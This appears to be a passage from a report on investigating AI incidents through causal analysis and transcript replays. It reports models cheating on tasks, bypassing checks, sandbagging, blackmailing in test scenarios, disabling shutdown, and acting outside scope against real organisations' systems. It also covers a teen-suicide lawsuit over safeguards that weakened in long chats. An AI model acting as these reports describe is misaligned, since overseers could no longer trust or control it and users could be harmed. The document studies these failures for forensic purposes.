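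Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The change also left the reasoning out of the stored transcripts, which could have distorted the analysis. He pointed to another change, on 9 February, when the model began deciding for itself how long to reason. That date fits the audit's figures better, but the timing alone does not establish the cause. Users could turn the new behaviour off, so the auditor could have run the same tasks with and without it.

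Averages can hide a severe fault that affects few people. When the Codex team investigated complaints in 2025, it tested every version of its command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no regression. It did find several small problems, including a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions, and concluded that no single large issue explained the complaints.

One of those versions had a serious fault for some users. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, deleted settings that tell other programs where to find shared software libraries. Most people would not have noticed, but for some who did scientific computing or used graphics processors, programs that Codex started fell back on much slower methods. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239, about 11 times as long.

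The fault did not exist in September, so it cannot explain complaints from that month. It slowed users' programs but did not make the model's answers worse. It remained until January 2026, when johnzfitch, an outside developer, traced it and OpenAI removed it. The Codex team had divided its traffic by operating system and server hardware, but not by how users had set up their libraries. Tests on a standard machine would probably have missed the fault in every version.

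## Testing causes by replaying the incident

Comparing dates and user groups can narrow down the possible causes, but it seldom establishes that a particular factor contributed to a particular failure. Investigators can test this by replaying the incident. They run the model again from a saved point in the transcript, change one factor, and count how often the failure recurs. To interpret the counts, they need a clear idea of what it means for several factors to cause one failure.

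### What a joint cause is

The simplest test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes that lawyers widely use this "but-for" test. It works well when an outcome needs several factors at once. If the pharmacy's assistant would have given the right answer with either a current note or a working leaflet lookup, the stale note and the empty lookup both pass the test, and both were causes.

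The test fails when each of two factors was enough by itself. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad whose bullets hit a man's heart and brain at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him without the other, so the test implies that neither caused his death. Similarly, if each of the overlapping prompt lines described earlier was enough to keep the answers short, the test would imply that neither line was a cause.

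In 1976, Kenneth Rothman introduced a way for epidemiologists to describe such cases. A "sufficient cause" is a set of component causes that together produce the outcome, but would not if any one of them were missing. Several different sets can produce the same disease. According to *Educational note*, the set that leads to a heart attack may include smoking and oral contraceptives in a younger woman, but neither in an older man. Removing a component prevents only the cases caused by a set that contains it.

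Rothman's approach also explains why percentages of causation need not add up to 100. *The causal pie model* paraphrases his example of a lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The lamp won't light if any of these is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. But because different sets of components can fit the same observations, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* considers the approach more useful for thinking about causes than for inferring them from data.

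In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define actual causes using equations that describe how each part of a system depends on the others. Halpern revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In the revised version, a factor is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they really were.

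For example, suppose the pharmacy's app displays an old help page with the same wrong advice whenever the model fails to respond. Under the but-for test, the model's answer would not count as a cause, because the customer would have read the same advice without it. Under Halpern's definition, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that the app did not display the page that evening. Without the model's answer, there would then have been no wrong advice, so the answer was a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the term preemption for this pattern, in which two routes could each have led to the outcome but only one operated. When both operate, as with the two bullets, Halpern's definition counts the pair as the cause and each bullet as part of it.

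Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a chosen model of the system. An investigator who doesn't know about the help page will never ask whether it matters. Disagreements about the cause of an incident are often about which factors to include in the model of the system.

### Counting failures when factors interact

These definitions assume that an outcome either follows from its causes or doesn't. But a language model fails with some probability, so investigators have to compare failure rates. In this invented example, factor A is a prompt that demands short answers and factor B is a search tool that has stopped returning results.

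| Factors present | Failures per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

There are 10 failures with both factors present and 1 with neither, a difference of 9. Removing only A reduces failures from 10 to 2, which prevents 8. Removing only B reduces them from 10 to 4, which prevents 6. These reductions add up to 14, although there are only 9 extra failures to prevent.

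A adds 3 failures by itself and B adds 1, but the other 5 occur only when both are present. Removing either factor prevents those 5, so adding the two reductions counts them twice. These 5 failures are the interaction, the part of the joint effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects (10 − 4 − 2 + 1). Removing A alone would therefore prevent 80% of the failures, and removing B alone would prevent 60%.

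The interaction can look large or small depending on the scale. A multiplies the failure rate by 4 and B doubles it, so if the effects multiplied, the joint rate would be 8, not far from the actual 10. Measured in extra failures, the joint effect is 9, which is 2.25 times the sum of the separate effects. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* uses this additive scale, which is usually better for incident work because it counts the failures that a repair would prevent.

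Some organisations will want shares that add up to the total. A common method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, introduces the factors in every possible order and averages what each one adds. A adds 3 failures if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 5.5. B adds 1 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. The shares add up to the total of 9 because the method splits the interaction equally.

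Shapley shares are a reasonable way to divide a bill if, for example, a developer and a deployer have agreed in advance to split compensation this way, but they are a poor guide to repairs. An engineer who reads that A accounts for 5.5 failures may expect removing A to leave 4.5, when it would leave only 2. The shares can also change if an investigator adds a third factor to the list, even though the system has not changed. Because the equal split is a convention, the shares are not evidence of who is more to blame.

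The rates also can't identify the cause of one particular failure. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins distinguished excess cases, which would not have occurred without the factor, from etiologic cases, in which the factor played a part. When both factors are present, A produces 8 excess failures per 1,000 sessions. But it may have played a part in all 10 failures, because the 2 sessions that would have failed without A might have failed in a different way.

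Interactions also take a lot of data to measure. If an investigator ran 1,000 sessions under each of the four conditions and got exactly the numbers in the table, the interaction would be 5 with a 95% margin of error of about 8, so it could easily be zero. The investigator would need about 5,300 sessions per condition, or more than 21,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An investigator who replays a session in which the failure is common needs far fewer runs.

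### How a replay works

A session happens only once, so nobody can observe what the pharmacy's model would have said that evening with a working lookup. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) argues that a claim about what one agent would have done must be based on knowledge of similar agents. With a language model, investigators can create the comparison group by running the same model many times from the same point. This requires the saved version, settings and context, and for an agent, a snapshot of the files it was working with.

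Investigators first choose a decision point just before the behaviour they want to explain. In the pharmacy incident, this point is after the lookup returned no results and before the model began its answer. The choice is harder in longer sessions because the model may have settled on a course of action much earlier.

In *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied a number-guessing task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by opening the file containing the answer. When they restarted it after different opening paragraphs of its written reasoning, it cheated in about 65% of runs after one opening and 38% after another. A replay that began later in the reasoning would have missed this effect. Investigators can restart from several points to find where the failure rate jumps.

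Next, the investigators edit one factor and leave everything else unchanged. In the pharmacy case, they could replace the empty result with the current leaflet. They then sample many continuations of both the edited and the original transcript. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 continuations for each sentence whose effect it tested, because a handful of runs is too few to support a claim about causes.

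Someone then has to grade the continuations against a written rule, preferably without knowing which version each one came from. If an AI model does the grading, a person should check a sample. Finally, the investigators compare each edited version with the unedited baseline and report the uncertainty. With 200 continuations per version, the pharmacy's results might look like this:

| Version replayed | Wrong answers out of 200 | Rate |
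|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 84 | 42% |
| Current leaflet supplied | 18 | 9% |
| Note corrected | 30 | 15% |
| Both repaired | 8 | 4% |

Supplying the leaflet lowers the rate of wrong answers by 33 percentage points and correcting the note lowers it by 27, each with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Repairing both lowers it by 38. The interaction is 22 points, give or take 10, so many of the wrong answers occurred only when both faults were present. The 4% that remain after both repairs must have some other cause. These figures come from one customer's conversation, and investigators could not learn from 2,000 more continuations of it how much the empty lookup mattered for other customers. They would have to replay a sample of the other conversations too.

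Edits often fail to do what the investigator intended. In a maths test, DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes underperformed on purpose after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. Singh and colleagues suspected that R1 had misread the prompt to mean that the user wanted a low score, so they added a sentence saying that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. After more thorough edits to correct the misreading, the rate was 6.3%. An investigator who stopped after the first edit would have underestimated the effect of the misreading.

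An edit can also change more than one thing. When the researchers presented the number-guessing task as a casual game, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But in its reasoning, the model also began to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The formal test setting may therefore have increased cheating by more than the 20-point difference.

Testing factors one at a time can hide interactions between them. In another of their experiments, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. It found a document showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor and target a population, and in 65% of runs it added a warning to the email. Changing the country to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change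 lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country mattered, but the other reasons had usually been enough to prompt a warning without it.

Text that an investigator writes may influence a model less than text the model could have produced itself. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect when inserted into a model's reasoning. Similar sentences that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

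After a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea again a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out. With this method, they found that sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed anyone, though a reader of the transcript might easily have taken them for the motive.

### Anthropic's changed diagnosis

Anthropic used replays to reassess the incidents described earlier, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. No customers were using the models, which ran without the security safeguards that customer versions have.

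In July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, meaning that it mainly blamed the test set-up rather than a tendency in the models to act in ways their developers did not intend. It had some good reasons. The prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and did not limit where they could search, and security tests often include realistic targets. The newest of the three models also stopped when it recognised that a target was real.

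By the end of August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to the causes it had identified: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment kept both after more careful reading, replays, follow-up questions to the models and analysis of their internal activity.

One experiment tested how Claude Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence during the incident. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in its written reasoning at only about 1% of its actions.

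This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the original reasoning did not address it for 27% of the actions. The original prompt had also described the environment as a simulation, which was a legitimate reason for some doubt. The comparison is fairer for an internal research model that had debated the question at length, and there the gap was smaller, at 66% against 31%.

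Replays then tested whether the model's interpretation affected its actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and stronger signs of a real system raised that share to about 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because if a sincere belief in the simulation had allowed the model to continue, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

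The model's belief about whether the target was real still affected what it did. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. An investigator who had tried only the weaker signs might have concluded that the model's behavior didn't depend on whether the target was real.

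Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three turns followed it. Without the reminder it never stopped. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per condition. If so, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 68–99% for the 90% rate and 19–64% for the 40% rate. The overall decline would still be convincing, but the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% would not.

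The company suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent actions override the instruction. But the older reminders were also further back in the text, and distance alone may weaken an instruction. Inserting three turns of harmless work after the reminder would help separate these explanations.

The other models responded to different edits. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays it acted against the target in about 69% of runs. When Anthropic added a record of the company's registration, the rate was 67%, so making real systems easier to recognise would have done little for this model. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of those runs involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

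The replays also weakened the most encouraging observation in the July report. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so its good behaviour in the original transcript may have been luck. Placing a neutral statement at the start of the model's reasoning raised the rate to 14%, so inserting text may itself have some effect. Investigators should include a neutral edit as a control. Here its effect was too small to undermine the main result, because a statement that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%.

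Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated. The model was also a but-for cause. In replays from the Mythos 5 decision point, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always declined. In Rothman's terms, the open connection and the model's tendency to proceed were component causes in the same set, so Anthropic did not need to choose between an operational failure and an alignment failure. The effect of changing the model also depends on the situation, since Opus 5 almost always proceeded at the research model's decision point.

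Anthropic also ran complete simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In a set of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be chance, but the 2-point gap between the newer models is not meaningful. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model wrote, correctly this time, that the situation was fake in some way.

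Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training. It found mildly biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined. Such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it. The company found no definitive root cause.

It did find a likely contributing factor. Anthropic had left a few training exercises out of the final Mythos 5, partly because early evidence suggested they made the model lazy. These exercises reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic later returned to a copy of the model saved midway through training and trained it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in the new version and 4.1 in the released one. More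 of this training evidently helps, but the experiment does not show where the biased reasoning came from. Because the new set was larger, the experiment also can't show how much the omitted exercises would have helped.

### How far to trust a replay

A replay starts with everything the model has already done, and some continuations may go wrong only because the model is continuing its earlier behavior. Replays of Mythos 5 from shortly before it committed to its plan can't show how often it would have reached that point from the start. The problem is worse when investigators give one model's transcript to another, as in the comparison with Opus 5, because the second model has to continue from actions it might never have taken.

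The effect of a factor may also be spread over the whole session, leaving no single decision point to find. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump.

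Investigators can't let an agent attack a real company again, so another model often has to simulate the tools. If the simulation is unrealistic, the agent may notice. Anthropic acknowledges in other research that simulated deployments "are never perfect replicas of real ones", and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Automated graders distort absolute rates more than differences. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, true failure rates of 1% and 10% will appear as about 6% and 14.5%. The difference hardly changes, but a tenfold increase looks like less than a threefold one. The problem is more serious if the edit itself influences the grader. For example, a grader may judge the same action more harshly in transcripts that repeatedly mention a real company.

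A model's answers about itself depend heavily on how someone asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to one question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75% of answers, but always admitted it had none when asked who had granted it. Kimi K2 Thinking defended its cheating as legitimate 80% of the time when Singh and colleagues asked it directly, but never when they put it in the position of an outsider reading the same transcript.

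Even so, Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because relying on the models' written reasoning had led to the overconfident claim in July. A model may not be able to report the answer, especially when the question is about bias. A large difference between otherwise identical replays deserves more weight than what the model says about itself.

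Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about whether its environment was simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the tools found an internal signal that it was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic did not treat the result as decisive. The company ran all these experiments on its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

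### The case for model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses "model forensics" to mean investigating why a model did something alarming. The essay separates misalignment, where the system knew that an action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The remedies differ. If a coding agent deletes monitoring code to make a program faster, requiring approval for deletions may be enough. An agent that deletes the code to escape monitoring would probably look for a way around that rule.

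The action alone rarely shows why a model took it, and the essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more benign explanation. When testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model made up different results. It had apparently mistaken the material for an attack of a kind it had been trained to ignore. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In another test, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider its ability to pursue its goals.

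These cases are a good reason not to assume bad intent, but "benign" is too favorable a description of some of them. A model that still blackmails someone in 18% of runs needs attention whatever the prompt said. The list is also a selection of examples, so it doesn't show how often such alarms are false.

*Model Incrimination*, a related research paper, describes a simple procedure and tries it in six test environments. Investigators first read the model's reasoning to collect possible explanations, then edit the environment to test what each explanation predicts. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

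In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and then save its work, a task that hundreds of existing errors could block. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. To look for signs that it knew the developer would object, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose the narrower review after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they accepted that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

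The main dispute is about how much an edit can prove. Singh and colleagues initially wrote that confusion about the user's wishes almost entirely explained why R1 and OpenAI's o3 underperformed in the maths test. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of o3, disagreed in the comments. In that study, o3 had underperformed under many prompts when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when the consequences were unrelated. Schoen argued that some combination of edits can nearly always make bad behaviour disappear, so this is poor evidence that the model was merely confused.

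The researchers replied that they had designed their edits to remove only the confusion and had developed them on R1 before trying them once on o3. They accepted that they had worded the claim about o3 too strongly, but remained confident about R1.

In Rothman's terms, if an edit stops the behaviour, the edited feature was a component of its cause in that setting, but a tendency to avoid certain consequences could be another component of the same set. In the earlier arithmetic, removing A prevents 80% of the failures, but B is still there and may later combine with something else. Testing o3 with different consequences, as Schoen's team did, is a better way to look for such a tendency than adding clearer instructions until the problem goes away.

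Investigators can also be too quick to accept an innocent explanation. In the case of Anthropic's security tests, the first explanation was innocent, and the replays weakened it. A company has an interest in finding that its model was confused, so it should test that explanation as hard as the alternative.

Investigators can measure how often forensic methods err by trying them on models whose hidden behaviour is already known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. AuditBench can measure whether investigators find a behaviour, but not whether they can identify its cause.

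*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes testing forensic methods by building pairs of models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. In one version, both models send money to an address that differs by one letter from the correct one. One model is instructed to do so, while the other is given a context that makes the wrong address appear correct. A forensic method that can't tell these two models apart in a test is not good enough to clear a model after a real incident.

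## Investigating harm that builds up over long conversations

A replay works best when investigators can find the point where a model went wrong, but some harms have no such point. A person may talk to a chatbot every day for months, with each response affecting what the person writes next. Many of the responses may look acceptable on their own. Investigators then have to study how the whole conversation developed, and the user's state becomes a contributing factor.

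### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025.

Raine and Raine say in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT gradually went from being their son's homework helper to his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, presented itself as understanding him better than his family did, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, including its stored memory, humanlike and flattering language, and instructions that favoured continuing a conversation over ending it.

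OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also argues that he tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. It attributes the harm at least partly to his failure to heed warnings and to other people's failure to respond to his distress.

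Earlier suicidal thoughts and missed signs at home could both have contributed to Adam's death without ruling out ChatGPT as a cause. The claim that ChatGPT did not cause the death is stronger, because it implies that Adam would probably have died even if ChatGPT had responded differently. In court, however, his parents have the burden of proving the opposite.

Each side's totals are also easy to misread. By his parents' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. But a chatbot's responses are usually longer than a user's messages, and every referral to a suicide hotline may add a mention, so the ratio is weak evidence of encouragement. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* describes a Washington Post analysis that found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. That count may differ from OpenAI's because the two used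 different definitions. Neither count shows when the warnings came or what ChatGPT wrote next.

OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it reported that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion of them sealed. Anyone without the full record is comparing summaries by two parties with an interest in the outcome.

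In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others and paused all 12 until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases and Adam's father opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A joint proceeding can examine ChatGPT's design once for all the cases, but each plaintiff still has to show how that design affected a particular person.

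The proceeding was still open in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law expected four new suits to join it. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

### Safeguards over many turns

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. When a user expressed suicidal intent, the model was supposed to refer them to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Classifiers, programs that score text or images for risk, blocked some harmful responses. Human reviewers handled threats to other people. OpenAI did not refer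 self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

OpenAI also acknowledged that these safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company added that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

Both weaknesses may have affected Adam's case. According to his parents, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, but never stopped a conversation. On his last night he sent a photograph whose meaning was clear from the earlier messages, and the system scored it 0%. A classifier that scores an image without the earlier messages can easily make this error. An investigator should confirm from server logs that the system produced these scores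 at the time, because someone who ran the same classifier on the transcripts later could get similar scores, which would not show what OpenAI's systems had detected.

Most published measurements of this weakening come from OpenAI. The Raines cite its report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o correctly handled requests for self-harm instructions in 100% of single-prompt tests but only 73.5% of multi-turn tests. The difference suggests that single-prompt tests can be falsely reassuring. However, the longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not account for the whole 26.5-point gap.

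OpenAI reports better results for newer models. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of suicide-related tests, up from 77%, and was over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in May the company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation. It also gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about serious risks in earlier chats. Safe responses improved by 50% in simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spanned several conversations, they improved by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant.

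OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is hard to know how much risk remains. If 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. As with the pharmacy's stale note, a mistake in a stored summary can affect every later conversation that uses it.

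### Coding a conversation turn by turn

To find out whether safeguards weakened in a case, investigators need to read the transcript in order and code each turn by the same rules. In a simple scheme, they rate the user's message 0 for no sign of risk, 1 for distress, 2 for suicidal thoughts, or 3 for a plan, preparation or attempt. They then record whether the response referred the user to help, encouraged or discouraged contact with another person, or gave harmful information. A turn at level 2 or 3 is a missed chance if the product could have intervened but did not.

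The table applies this scheme to five exchanges as Adam's parents describe them.

| What Adam disclosed | Level | ChatGPT's response, according to his parents | Missed chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and a lack of feeling, late 2024 | 1 | Explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more | No |
| That he found the thought of suicide calming, late 2024 | 2 | Described such thoughts as common among anxious people | Yes, unless it also referred him to help |
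| Photographs of injuries from an attempt, March 2025 | 3 | Continued the conversation | Unclear without the full response |
| A wish to leave a sign so that someone would stop him | 3 | Urged him not to | Yes |
| A photograph of his preparations, 11 April 2025 | 3 | Gave practical information | Yes |

The fourth exchange may be the most important for prevention. If the account is accurate, Adam was looking for a way to let his family intervene, and ChatGPT discouraged him. A search for forbidden content might miss that response because it need not contain any instructions. But one side selected these exchanges, so they can't show how often ChatGPT responded this way. To find out, investigators would have to code the whole record, or every flagged conversation plus a random sample of the rest.

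Coders who know that someone died will tend to read ordinary messages as warnings. To limit this, they should read only up to the turn they are rating, and the material should include conversations from users who came to no known harm. Two people, at least one with clinical training, should code independently and report how often they agree.

Investigators can then use the codes to test OpenAI's account as well as the family's. Suppose 375 messages reached level 2 or 3 and ChatGPT gave referrals after 105 of them. If it gave referrals after 60 of the first 75 messages and 45 of the last 300, the rate fell from 80% to 15%. If it gave them after 21 of the first 75 and 84 of the last 300, the rate was 28% throughout. OpenAI could truthfully report more than 100 referrals in either case, but only the first would be evidence of weakening.

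The share of a user's messages that are flagged matters as well as the number. Adam's parents report that his flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, and that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. Both rose roughly eightfold, so the share of his messages that showed risk may have changed little. The rise in total use was itself a warning sign, and a monitor that tracked only the share would have missed it.

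Coders should count a safeguard as a missed chance only if it existed at the time. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in February 2026 it was still preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Neither existed in April 2025, so coders should record their absence as a design gap, separate from existing safeguards that failed.

### Comparing early and late responses

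Coding responses for safety can show that they became less safe, but not why. Users may write more difficult messages as their condition worsens, which would make a model seem to get worse even if it hadn't changed. Investigators can check whether the model's behavior changed by inserting the same test message after different stretches of conversation, with stored memory on and off.

In this invented example, the test message expresses suicidal thoughts and the investigators sample 200 responses under each condition.

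| Text before the test message | Memory | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 190 (95%) |
| None | On | 176 (88%) |
| 300 turns of homework help | Off | 184 (92%) |
| 300 turns from the real conversation | Off | 144 (72%) |
| 300 turns from the real conversation | On | 124 (62%) |

Length alone lowers the rate by 3 points, which could be chance. Replacing the homework with the real conversation lowers it by another 20, with a 95% margin of error of about 7. A limit on session length would therefore help less than training on conversations in which the model has already drifted into going along with the user. Adding memory to the real conversation lowers the rate by a further 10 points, give or take 9, so investigators should look at what the memory contains.

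Stored memory could raise or lower the risk. Adam's parents say that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Those facts could have prompted more caution or sustained the intimacy that his parents blame. To find out, investigators need the exact entries that the scaffolding inserted on each date, and they should test the effect of removing them one at a time and all together.

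Investigators also need to date changes to the product. According to the complaint, on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the "disallowed content" in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and told ChatGPT to "take extra care" instead. Adam's parents link this change to his growing use of ChatGPT. But it could affect users only once OpenAI had trained or instructed a model to follow it, so an investigator has to find out when that happened. Adam's condition was also changing during those weeks. The overly flattering GPT-4o update of late April 2025 came after his death, so it can't have contributed to it.

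These tests measure the model's responses, not what the user would have done. Once a replay changes one response, the user's real next message may no longer make sense. A simulated user can continue the conversation, as in OpenAI's newer tests, but it can't show how Adam would have reacted. These replays may also generate dangerous text, so they should run under restricted access, with clinical advice and support for the people who grade them.

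### Evidence from outside the chat

A transcript contains only what the user chose to write. Investigators also need to ask family, friends, teachers and doctors what they saw, and to check the person's other messages and searches. They should do this with the family's consent and collect no more than they need.

The evidence in this case conflicts. Matthew Raine (2025), Adam's father, told the US Senate that the family "had no idea" he was suicidal, and that they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media when they got into his phone. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, Adam often slept late into the day, but he also went to the gym most nights with his brother, had improving grades and looked forward to returning to school. OpenAI, by contrast, says others missed obvious signs of distress. It also says that Adam had told ChatGPT that a new medicine made his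 suicidal thoughts worse, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere online.

Medical records could show when the medicine changed, and his browsing history could show whether he found the same information elsewhere before or after ChatGPT gave it to him. If he already had it, getting it from ChatGPT may have made less difference, but ChatGPT could still have had a large effect on his isolation.

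Some of these factors may also depend on one another. If ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress, its behaviour partly caused their failure to respond. An investigator who lists "the family did not notice" as a separate cause would overstate the family's part and understate ChatGPT's.

### What one case and a population can show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, as WKBW reported, that is more than a million people a week. The figure shows how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, but not whether it makes their crises better or worse, since many were already in distress when they opened it.

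Even a reliable estimate of a chatbot's average effect on suicide would not show whether it contributed to a particular death. Suppose that 100 people in a large group would die by suicide without the chatbot. With it, 30 of them survive because it persuades them to get help, but 20 others die who would otherwise have lived. The total falls to 90, but the chatbot contributed to 20 of those deaths, and the average effect can't be used to identify which ones.

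Investigators can't tell from a single transcript how often conversations like it end in harm. They study Adam's conversations because he died and his parents searched his devices. Similar conversations may have ended well or gone unread, and nobody can count them from his transcript. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a random sample of long, high-risk conversations and some way of learning what happened to the users afterwards.

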